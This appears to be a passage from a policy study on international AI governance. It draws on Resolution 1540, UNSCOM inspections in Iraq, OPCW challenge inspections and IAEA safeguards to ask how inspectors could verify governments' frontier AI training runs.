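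An AI resolution modeled on Security Council Resolution 1540 could bind every government within weeks of a vote without authorizing any inspections. To authorize them, its drafters would have to add the same powers that Russia and China have resisted giving the 1540 Committee.

### Whether the Council may legislate

Many governments questioned the Security Council's right to make rules for everyone at an open debate on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote on Resolution 1540. India was worried that the Council would both define the non-proliferation rules and monitor them, and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Algeria said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate. Switzerland thought the Council could do so only in exceptional circumstances and where the need was urgent. The United Kingdom denied that the resolution was legislation and presented it as a cooperative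 way to strengthen the treaties. All fifteen Council members voted in favour, including two of the critics, Algeria and Pakistan (UN Security Council, 2004).

Lawyers usually use "legislation" to mean a general and abstract rule, one that applies to all states and to an indefinite number of future cases. Supporters of the Council's power to make such rules begin with Article 39 of the Charter, which refers to "any threat to the peace" without requiring that the threat come from a particular country. Under the Tadić judges' broad reading of Article 41, a law against terrorist financing is a measure short of armed force that the Council may impose.

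Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, argued that making law by treaty had become too slow for urgent problems, and welcomed Resolution 1373 as a new tool that could benefit the world if the Council used it prudently. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, also accepted that the Council may legislate, as long as its rules serve international peace and security and are proportionate to the threat.

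Opponents argue that the Council's founders gave it a policing role, to deal with crises as they arise. States normally make general rules by treaty, and each government decides whether to accept them. When the Council legislates, fifteen governments decide for 193, and five of the fifteen can veto any rule that would inconvenience them. Resolution 1422, which Wang counts among the Council's legislative acts, shows how the veto can shape such rules. In June 2002 the United States vetoed an extension of the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia because it feared that the International Criminal Court might prosecute American personnel. In July the Council adopted the resolution, which asked the court to wait twelve months before opening any case against peacekeepers from states that had not joined it. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa protested in a joint letter.

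Wang denies that the Council has acquired a legislative power or is the lawmaking branch of a world government. Wang classes Resolutions 1373 and 1540 as acts of *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for, but holds that they are nonetheless binding and not ultra vires. Despite their different theories, Wang and Talmon would both tell a government that it has to comply with Resolution 1540.

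The supporters probably have the stronger legal argument. Articles 39 and 41 are broadly worded, and since 2004 nearly every government has reported to the 1540 Committee, including many that objected at first. India, for example, now trains other countries' officials to implement Resolution 1540. But that resolution let governments write their own laws and did not require them to admit inspectors, so their acceptance of it is weak evidence that they would tolerate a resolution that sent foreign staff into their companies' laboratories.

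According to Wang, the Council has mostly avoided such resolutions in the past decade, partly because it learned from the resistance to Resolution 1540 and partly because relations among the major powers have worsened. It did require states in 2014 to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, and in 2017 to collect data on air passengers. In both cases it could build on existing counter-terrorism law, and all five permanent members took the threat seriously. Hou (2023) defines such resolutions more broadly, including those against migrant smuggling.

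The Security Council's recent attempts to make rules for a new technology failed. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution urging states not to develop nuclear weapons for placement in orbit, where a 1967 treaty already bans them from stationing such weapons. Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft the following month, which called for a ban on all weapons in space, received seven votes in favour and seven against. An AI resolution would require the Council to agree on a new rule, when its members could not agree even to reaffirm the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

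### A data centre outside the treaty

Resolution 1540 does not mention AI. In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini concludes that the resolution does not cover AI-enabled weapons such as autonomous drones, and proposes either amending it or adopting a new one. The resolution may still cover AI that could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, a use that Nicolini's study sets aside. It covers "technology" that could be used to design these weapons, if a relevant treaty or a national control list includes it. A government that put a model with advanced biological skills on its export control list could argue that the duty to secure such technology now applied to the model. Other governments could leave it off their lists, so coverage would be patchy.

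Suppose states create an AI agency by treaty, and one UN member refuses to join. An American company rents a data centre there that is large enough to train a frontier model.

The treaty could not bind a host government that had not joined, so the agency's inspectors would need that government's permission to enter the country. The treaty's members could still act within their own jurisdictions. If the United States had joined, it could order the company to report its training runs and hand over records, wherever the computers were. Members could also refuse to sell the host advanced chips, as Belfield proposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a similar penalty by forbidding its members to trade certain dangerous chemicals with states outside it. A host that had joined could withdraw and, under a clause like the convention's, be free of inspections ninety days after giving notice.

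A Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would oblige the host state to pass a law on large data centres, perhaps with a licence for each site and penalties for secret training runs. The state could set a lenient standard, license the data centre and describe this as compliance. If the resolution kept the 1540 definition of a non-state actor, the law would not have to cover a project run by the host government itself. A committee would ask the state for a report, but inspectors could visit only if the state invited them.

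Once the Council had found a threat to the peace, it could go further and order the host to admit inspectors. The order could let them examine the chips, interview engineers and copy the records of training runs. The host could not refuse by citing an investment treaty that protected the company's secrets. The Council could instead order the host to follow the AI treaty's inspection rules without joining the treaty, as Resolution 1718 did with North Korea and the NPT. Either order would bind the host for as long as it remained in force, and the host could not end it by giving notice.

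If the host still shut the inspectors out, it would be violating the Charter, and the Council would have to vote again to impose sanctions. The treaty's members could stop selling it chips without waiting for that vote. For a country that cannot make its own chips, a firm export ban might well be a stronger reason to admit inspectors than a Council order that nobody enforces.

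## Imposed inspection in Iraq, 1991–1998

The Security Council went much further with Iraq than with North Korea. From 1991 to 1998 it required Iraq to open any site to inspectors and kept severe trade sanctions in force while Iraq resisted. American and British aircraft were usually close enough to strike. If a Council mandate secures access anywhere, it should have done so in Iraq.

### The ceasefire terms and the May 1991 letters

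The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of a formal ceasefire after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held. A special commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the declared chemical, biological and missile sites and any others it chose, while the head of the IAEA would take charge of the nuclear work. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Cuba voted against the resolution, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

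Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April 1991. The Council expected a quick job, allowing 45 days to draw up a plan and another 45 to carry it out. But the resolution did not mention visas, immunities, samples or photographs. The UN settled these matters in an exchange of letters with Iraq's foreign minister, which took effect on 14 May. According to a United Nations account of the commission, Iraq agreed that inspectors could:

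- move around the country "without advance notice", with their own equipment and transport;
- enter any site, above or below ground, and inspect any number of sites at once;
- examine and copy any relevant record, and conduct interviews;
- take samples of any kind and send them abroad for analysis;
- photograph sites from the ground or the air, and install monitoring equipment.

Iraq also had to house the inspectors at no cost and protect them.

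The Charter already bound Iraq to admit inspectors, but they also needed detailed rules that Iraqi officials had accepted in writing, which the letters provided. If the resolution founding an AI inspectorate omitted such details, such as rules for copying model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the host government could bargain over them.

### The standoffs of 1991

Within weeks, in late June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors from intercepting vehicles carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. A United Nations chronology records that the Council's president deplored the incident and asked the Secretary-General to send a high-level mission to Baghdad. Iraq promised the mission immediate access, and the inspectors later oversaw the destruction of the calutrons.

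On 15 August the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 707, which condemned Iraq's violations and demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the 2003 war. Three weeks later Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters. The Council then spent weeks asking Iraq to accept Resolution 707 formally and in writing, although it did not legally need Iraq's acceptance. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reports that Iraq at first replied only orally and mentioned only Resolution 687.

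Later that September, nuclear inspectors found a large collection of documents on Iraq's attempt to build a bomb. Iraqi officials seized some of the documents and refused to let the team leave with the rest, so the inspectors stayed in the car park for four days. Iraq let them leave with the papers after the Council's president threatened enforcement action by Council members. It also dropped its objections to the helicopters.

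### Two years without a monitoring plan

Resolution 715, which the Council adopted unanimously on 11 October 1991, approved plans for long-term monitoring to stop Iraq from rebuilding its weapons. The plans took legal effect at once. Iraq called them unlawful and did not accept them until 26 November 1993.

During those two years the Council relied mainly on statements by its president, which need the agreement of all fifteen members but impose no new duties. In July 1992 Iraq kept a team of inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture. UNSCOM had reliable information that weapons archives were stored there, and the Council called the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" of the ceasefire resolution. Inspectors entered more than three weeks after the dispute began and found signs that someone had removed material in the meantime. An AI developer would need far less time to delete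 a model or copy it elsewhere.

In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM from flying its own aircraft into the country. The Council warned twice of "serious consequences", France, the United Kingdom and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq without China's support, and Iraq then let the flights resume. This sequence may not be evidence that force works. Zedalis argues in *Dealing with the Weapons Inspections Crisis in Iraq* that the raids were mainly a response to other provocations, including Iraqi incursions into Kuwait and missiles near the no-fly zones.

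The next dispute, over cameras at two missile test sites, ended in a compromise that July. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, got permission to install the cameras on the condition that they stay switched off for the time being. The deal ended the immediate threat of another attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N., Iraq Reach ‘Interim Accord’ on Missile Test Sites* (1993).

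Iraq probably accepted Resolution 715 in November 1993 because it hoped to sell oil again. In autumn 1994 it threatened to stop cooperating with the inspectors unless the Council lifted the ban on its oil exports, under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, by 10 October. It also moved troops towards Kuwait. The United States began sending forces to the region, and the Council unanimously demanded that Iraq withdraw. Iraq pulled its troops back and resumed work with the inspectors.

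### How the biological weapons came to light

Iraq denied in April 1991 that it had a biological weapons programme, and later admitted only to defensive research. UNSCOM's inspectors checked these claims by calculating what the Iraq Inquiry calls a "material balance", which was what Iraq had imported or produced minus what it had used or destroyed. Iraq had to explain anything left over. On 1 July 1995, faced with evidence it could no longer dispute, Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but denied having put biological agents into weapons.

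Later that month Iraq threatened to end all cooperation by 31 August unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for hiding information, dropped its deadline and handed over a large cache of documents from a chicken farm. It now admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. Stephen Black, a former UNSCOM official writing in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Iraq A New Approach* (2002), lists bulk production of anthrax and botulinum toxin, as well as at least 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs.

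This was one of UNSCOM's greatest successes, and it owed little to new orders from the Council, which adopted no new resolution on access that year. Inspectors forced the first admission through patient accounting, and the government probably made the second to pre-empt what a defector might reveal. AI inspectors could keep similar accounts of chip purchases and electricity use, and might learn as much from a disaffected engineer as from a site visit.

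In March 1996 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1051, which obliged every state to notify UNSCOM and the IAEA of sales to Iraq of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Inspectors could then find the goods in Iraq, tag them and check how their owners used them. A Council order to report large shipments of AI chips could work in much the same way.

### The 1996 rules for sensitive sites

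By 1996 UNSCOM was investigating Iraq's methods of hiding weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The Washington Institute explains that the Special Republican Guard, which protected the regime, also ran the concealment. Inspectors who searched for documents or missiles were therefore asking to enter the bases of Saddam Hussein's bodyguards. In March Iraq delayed teams at five sites for up to 17 hours, and in June it refused entry.

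The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1060 on 12 June. It demanded immediate access to every site UNSCOM designated. The next day Iraq turned away another team. The Council condemned this and asked Ekéus to go to Baghdad, where he and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, signed an agreement on 22 June. Iraq promised access to all sites, and UNSCOM accepted special procedures at those Iraq called sensitive.

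What Ekéus conceded is still in dispute. He told the Iraq Inquiry that the procedures allowed some delay, but that inspectors kept control of the site by watching its exits and flying over it. He said every Council member except the United States and the United Kingdom welcomed the arrangement. Some members thought it limited rights that the Council had already granted. In an exchange of letters with Ekéus, the American scholar Daniel Byman relied on an account by Ekéus's successor to argue that UNSCOM had agreed to avoid certain sites. Ekéus replied that Iraq had promised the opposite in writing.

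The written promise supports Ekéus, but his critics can point to what Iraq did next. Less than a month later, it blocked a team outside Baghdad, The Independent reported. According to a declassified US Department of Defense paper, Ekéus saw no other way to make Iraq comply, and Iraq then used the procedures to delay and limit inspections. A government whose armed forces shared a data centre with a commercial developer would have good reason to ask AI inspectors for similar procedures.

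### Presidential sites and a divided Council

The Council continued to appear united for another year. In June 1997, after Iraq barred inspectors from more sites and endangered their helicopters, all fifteen members supported Resolution 1115, which condemned Iraq and postponed the regular reviews of sanctions. But the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Responds to Iraqi Intransigence* reports that American diplomats first had to overcome a Chinese veto threat, and that Russia and France had planned to abstain.

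In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside a sensitive site filmed people burning documents and tipping the ash into a river. Iraq then declared several "presidential sites" out of bounds. On 23 October the Council adopted Resolution 1134, which threatened travel restrictions on Iraqi officials, but only ten members voted for it. China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained (Congressional Research Service, *Iraq-Kuwait*, 2003). Six days later Iraq demanded that all American inspectors leave, and the timing suggests that it had taken note of the vote.

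The demand briefly reunited the Council, which imposed the travel restrictions unanimously on 12 November. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day, and UNSCOM withdrew most of its staff. Russia reached a deal with Iraq that brought everyone back within about a week but did not settle the question of the presidential sites. In January 1998 Iraq stopped working with one team, saying it had too many Americans and Britons.

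With American forces gathering in the region, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Aziz on 23 February. It covered eight presidential sites totalling about 31.5 square kilometres, where a UN survey team had found mostly guesthouses, villas and artificial lakes. At least two senior diplomats would accompany each inspection there. UNSCOM's head, by then the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, would still decide with the IAEA when to inspect. Butler defended the deal in public but worried privately about loopholes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chief Arms Inspector Joins Albright in Defending Iraq Accord*.

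The Council endorsed the memorandum unanimously in Resolution 1154 and warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it broke its promises. Zedalis notes that some members had wanted the text to authorize force but could not persuade the others. Inspectors completed their first visits to all eight sites on 4 April. The Arms Control Association quotes an UNSCOM official who had expected no major discoveries. Iraq could have removed anything portable from the sites during the months of argument.

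### The withdrawal and bombing of December 1998

On 5 August, soon after Butler declined to certify that Iraq had disarmed, Iraq suspended all disarmament work with the inspectors. The Council unanimously condemned the decision in September and cancelled further sanctions reviews until Iraq reversed it. On 31 October Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM. In another unanimous resolution, the Council called this a "flagrant violation". Iraq agreed to resume cooperation in mid-November, when American and British air strikes were imminent, but on 15 December Butler reported that it was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left, and the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq from 16 to 19 December without asking the Council for authorization.

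Council members' reactions to the bombing ranged from muted approval to open criticism, and Russia recalled its ambassador from Washington. Lawyers also disagreed. Ruth Wedgwood of Yale argued that the ceasefire had only suspended a war fought by national armies, whose governments could resume it if Iraq broke the terms. Zedalis replied that the Council had authorized the war, written the ceasefire and kept control of the matter, so only the Council could decide to use force again. The bombing was supposed to enforce the inspections but ended them, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002.

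### What UNSCOM achieved, and why few people believed it

By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had sent more than 250 inspection missions to Iraq. More than a thousand people from over forty countries served on its teams. Most were on loan from their governments, which later exposed UNSCOM to charges of spying. It spent about $25 million to $30 million a year in cash. Governments supplied aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice that amount, which puts the full cost at perhaps $75 million to $90 million a year. The cash came largely from the defeated country itself, first from frozen Iraqi assets and later from Iraqi oil sales, and an AI inspectorate would have no equivalent source.

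According to Black, the inspectors forced Iraq to declare more than 80 additional Scud missiles and about 30,000 additional chemical munitions, some of them unfilled. They also supervised the destruction of all the chemical weapons and production facilities Iraq had declared. When the work stopped, UNSCOM still considered Iraq's missile, chemical and biological declarations incomplete and inaccurate.

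After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for hidden weapons. In an essay for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Ekéus writes that the Group found that by 1997 UNSCOM and the IAEA had completed their task and all the prohibited items were gone. The Conversation also reports that the Group confirmed Iraq had no remaining weapons of mass destruction. Ekéus ran UNSCOM for six years, and his summary is somewhat generous. The Group found no militarily significant stockpiles, but it did find a small number of old chemical munitions, and it concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart some programmes once sanctions ended.

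Iraq was largely to blame for the disbelief in its declarations. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons, without inspectors or proper records, in breach of Resolution 687. When it admitted this in March 1992, UNSCOM had to search for fragments to work out how many weapons had been destroyed. Iraq may have been telling the truth about some of them, but it could no longer prove it. It also issued a series of "full, final and complete" accounts of its biological programme, and international experts unanimously rejected the fifth in 1997.

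Outsiders guessed at what was still unknown about Iraq's weapons. In early 1997, the Washington Institute reported that Iraq was believed to have an operational missile force with chemical or biological warheads. Later searches did not find one. In 1998, tests found traces of the nerve agent VX on warhead fragments, and an Iraqi document suggested that Iraq had misstated how many chemical weapons it had used against Iran. Both discoveries concerned old weapons, but governments that already distrusted Iraq could read them as signs of a hidden arsenal.

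Inspectors can confirm that a weapon exists by finding it, but they cannot prove that a whole country has none, however many searches they make. This problem would be worse for AI, because a deleted model may leave nothing to examine, whereas a destroyed missile leaves an engine that a laboratory can test. A copy of a model also fits on equipment small enough to carry. An agreement would therefore have to specify in advance what evidence of deletion inspectors would accept, and require them to witness the deletion.

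### What made Iraq open its doors

Iraq's basic legal duties stayed almost the same from 1991 to 1998, while its cooperation rose and fell repeatedly, so the mandate cannot explain why Iraq gave way when it did. Six of the seven resolutions the Council adopted on access between 1996 and 1998 were unanimous, and Iraq defied most of them within months. This record contradicts the claim that a Council-created body gets more access because it has more legal authority. The mandate still gave UNSCOM the right to choose sites, made each refusal a violation that the whole Council could condemn, and gave the sanctions a stated end.

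Threats of force have the best record of resolving individual disputes. Iraq yielded under threat in September 1991, July 1993, February 1998 and November 1998. The Conversation credits Ekéus with invoking such threats at the right moments without exhausting the Council's patience, so that Iraq suffered fewer strikes than were threatened. Threats got inspectors into particular buildings, but Iraq still hid its biological weapons programme for almost four years after the standoff in the car park.

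Sanctions gave Iraq a lasting reason to cooperate, as the deadlines it set in 1994 and 1995 showed. By early 1997 they had cost Iraq more than $100 billion in oil revenue, according to the Washington Institute, and caused ordinary Iraqis severe hardship. They might have worked better if Iraq had trusted that full disclosure would end the oil embargo. It had reason to doubt this, because the United States insisted that the embargo remain until Iraq had obeyed all the Council's resolutions, not just those on weapons, and could veto a decision that Iraq had done enough.

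Iraq probably accepted such sweeping inspections because it had been defeated in war. The closest precedent Ekéus offers is the commission that disarmed Germany after the First World War. Defeat also left Iraq with few supporters on the Council and foreign aircraft patrolling parts of its airspace. The influence of the defeat faded as Iraq recovered diplomatically and France, Russia and China lost interest in punishing it.

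Ekéus emphasizes the Council's united support and proposes a permanent Council body to verify that states have no illicit weapons programmes. Unity helped, since a threat is more credible when no permanent member argues against it. But the Council had united in response to an invasion that almost every government condemned. A dispute over an AI laboratory would be unlikely to produce the same agreement, and a permanent body would have to keep working even when the Council was divided.

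### Inspections backed by troops

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace drew a more drastic lesson in August 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade Iraq. Its president, Jessica Mathews, proposed "coercive inspections". The Council would create a multinational force, mostly American, to get inspectors into any site at any time. The United States would promise not to invade as long as the inspections were working. If Iraq obstructed them, the alternative would be to overthrow its government.

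Charles Boyd, a retired American general, worked out the military details. Armoured and airborne brigades would wait in Jordan, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. During an inspection, Iraqi forces in the area would be forbidden to fly or drive, and any that did would come under attack. The chief inspector would decide which sites to visit and whether to bring soldiers, without asking the Council. He could also withdraw his team and call for an air strike on the site. Boyd expected the disarmament phase to take less than two years.

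The plan addressed a weakness of UNSCOM, which had to ask the Security Council in New York for help each time Iraqi guards refused its inspectors entry. It also depended on a united Council and on Iraq believing an American promise. In November 2002 the Council unanimously ordered stronger inspections but never created the force, and the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003.

A force of this kind could threaten a small country that hosted a secret data centre, but nobody could station one around the United States or China. Advocates of the force also assumed that Iraq still had weapons programmes and that Saddam Hussein would never willingly give them up. The stockpiles no longer existed, so inspectors would not have found them even if soldiers had taken them into every palace in Iraq. The Council would still have had to decide how many unsuccessful searches were enough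 to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

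## Negotiated inspection under treaties

Governments that join a treaty accept inspectors voluntarily, whereas Iraq accepted intrusive inspections after losing a war. Treaty members negotiate beforehand how much warning inspectors must give, where they may go and what the host may keep covered. The most far-reaching inspection rights they have granted are challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and complementary access and special inspections under agreements with the IAEA.

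### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) lets any member demand an inspection of "any facility or location" that another member controls, and the host has no right to refuse.

Suppose a government suspects that a neighbour is making nerve agent on an army base. It sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council, describing the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour. At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the neighbour's territory, the Director-General must tell the neighbour which site they want to inspect. The team may not include citizens of either country.

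The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of all its members (31 of the 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Unlike a Security Council measure, the inspection goes ahead unless this majority objects.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* counts the next deadlines from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport:

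- By hour 12, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- By hour 24, the host accepts the perimeter that the accuser has drawn around the site or proposes another, which must enclose all of the first.
- By hour 36, the host brings the team to the perimeter. Inspectors can then film and log traffic at the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air, soil and wipe samples in a 50-metre band outside.
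- For up to 72 hours after that, the two sides may go on arguing about the perimeter. If they cannot agree, the host's version stands.
- By hour 108, the host lets the inspectors in.

The inspectors may then stay for 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. Counting the 12 hours' notice, inspectors can enter the site as late as five days after the host learns which site is under suspicion. The timetable is faster for chemical plants that the host has already declared to the OPCW. The team must reach those within 24 hours of landing, and a briefing of up to three hours can delay it further.

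The inspection team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of its return, and the final report goes to every member of the convention. The Executive Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the rules and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it may make the requesting state pay some of the cost.

### What the host may cover up

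Under managed access, the host negotiates with the inspectors over access to each part of the site and may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The annex lists ways to do this. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether certain chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose only a certain number of buildings to inspect or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room.

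In return, the host must allow as much access as it can, subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches, and may not use managed access to hide a violation. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has covered does not involve a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

British officials helped develop these methods in the late 1980s by running trial inspections at their own military sites. The compromise is reasonable for chemicals because a sheet over a control panel does not hide the reactor vessels and pipes beside it, and inspectors can detect a nerve agent's breakdown products in a wipe sample without learning anything else about the factory.

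### Why members have not used the right

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States has accused other members of breaking the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking it at the Guantánamo Bay naval base, but neither government asked for inspectors.

On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria, and a week later American, British and French forces bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. It also questions the choice of one target, the Barzeh research centre, where OPCW inspectors had reported no banned activity after a visit in 2017.

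Deterrence may have worked on some members, which would help explain the lack of requests. A government that expects inspectors at any site within days may decide not to cheat. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013, and still nobody requested an inspection.

Governments may also fear retaliation. A government that demands to inspect a rival's army base can expect the rival to demand an inspection of one of its own bases or company laboratories.

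A third fear is that inspectors will find nothing. The accuser has to disclose some of what it knows, perhaps exposing an intelligence source, and then wait up to five days, which gives the host time to remove evidence. If inspectors found nothing, a guilty host could more easily claim innocence, and the accuser would face a review of whether its request was abusive. Members also have milder options, such as putting questions to another government, which has ten days to answer. In October 2021, 45 members did this over the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own. In Syria, the OPCW already had a fact-finding mission, so a challenge inspection would have added less there than elsewhere.

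It is impossible to tell from the record which explanation matters most, because there would be no inspections whether the right deterred every violator or every member was afraid to use it. Some officials and analysts have long worried that the right will stop deterring violators if no member ever uses it. A right to request challenge inspections under an AI treaty could easily go unused for the same reasons, particularly between the United States and China, since each would have many laboratories that the other could demand to inspect in retaliation.

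### The IAEA's complementary access

The IAEA's standard inspections concentrate on nuclear sites that a state has declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. In 1997 the agency's Board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state may accept or decline.

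A state that accepts the protocol declares much more, including its uranium mines, its nuclear research and the factories that make certain equipment. The agency can then ask for complementary access with 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already on a nuclear site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency makes the request itself, so no government has to make an accusation and no council votes on it.

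Inspectors have a weaker right of access outside declared locations. They may choose any location in the country, but only to take environmental samples, and a state that cannot let them in may offer a neighbouring location or another way to settle the question. The state can also insist on managed access to protect commercial secrets.

Even this limited right is valuable because inspectors can detect traces of uranium. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran (Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad) after visits in 2019 and 2020. The particles at Turquzabad survived an apparent attempt to clean up the site before the inspectors came. The inspectors found particles at the other two sites even though Iran had delayed their access for months.

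By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). That left 47 without one, almost three decades after the IAEA Board approved the model protocol. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the Board in June 2026, calls a safeguards agreement combined with a protocol the current standard for verification. Some governments do not want to meet that standard. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Inspectors could not use these short-notice visits to check a suspected undeclared site.

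Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that IAEA staff made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 2025, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. Most of the visits are routine inspections of declared sites. Complementary accesses are a small share, but the IAEA uses them regularly, in friendly states as well as suspect ones, whereas OPCW members have not used challenge inspections. Baker attributes the difference between older agreements and Additional Protocols to the much lower political bar for inspecting a suspect site under the Protocols. Because inspectors routinely visit countries such as Canada and Japan, a request to visit another country does not insult its government.

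Baker's overall verdict is favourable. The combination of a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol has had no known major failures. This record is encouraging, but an undetected programme would not appear in it, and the states most likely to cheat can decline the protocol. The IAEA also relies on national intelligence services for tips about where to look.

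Governments can also withdraw consent. Iran applied the protocol without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the agency (IAEA, 2026). In mid-November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to key facilities, and the agency was asking Iran for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

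### Special inspections and the North Korean refusal

The IAEA's right to special inspections predates the Additional Protocol and does not depend on it. The agency can request a special inspection when a state's declarations and routine inspections do not give it enough information to do its job. It must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement to go beyond the places it usually inspects. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent", and the state must then grant it without delay.

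North Korea tested this right in 1993. It had told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's chemists analysed samples from the plant and concluded that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two places where the waste from the undeclared work might be, and in February the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to nuclear work. The Board gave it a month to comply, and North Korea responded by giving its first notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got the access they had requested.

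A year earlier, the agency had carried out a special inspection in Romania without difficulty, at the request of a new government that wanted to expose a secret plutonium experiment under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The agency did not request one in Syria after Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007, although several governments thought it should. Like challenge inspections, special inspections amount to a public accusation. The agency detected the North Korean discrepancy through routine samples and careful chemistry, but to act on it, the agency needed the government's consent when the government was least likely to give it.

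### Transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a general explanation for these limits in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to build certain weapons. Each would need to see enough of the other's activity to be confident of catching any cheating. But inspectors who see that much may also learn where the other side is weak, and their government could use that knowledge to attack. If catching cheating requires more inspection than a state can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

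Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq fits the argument well, because inspectors looking for weapons records had to enter the bases of Saddam Hussein's bodyguards, and the United States wanted to remove him. The targets of American and British strikes in December 1998 included those guards' barracks. Iraq may therefore have obstructed inspectors partly to protect itself from attack, but this looked the same as a government hiding weapons.

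Commercial secrets can cause the same problem. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing proprietary information. They expect governments to accept more transparency about AI the more dangerous they perceive it to be. This is plausible, but a government that thinks AI is extremely dangerous may also think it is extremely valuable and guard it more closely.

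AI makes the trade-off harsher in one respect, because the host must worry about theft as well as attack. An inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas one who learns the layout of a uranium plant does not acquire the plant. Inspectors would need methods to verify specific facts, such as how much computing a training run used, without exposing the weights or the training data.

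Baker is optimistic that researchers can develop such methods, and notes that states have made comparable concessions before. Nearly all disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker also calculates that inspecting the chips in large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. But this optimism depends on considerable preparation, including secure inspection methods that did not exist when Baker wrote and a small initial system that governments could quickly expand.

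### A suspected training run in a data centre

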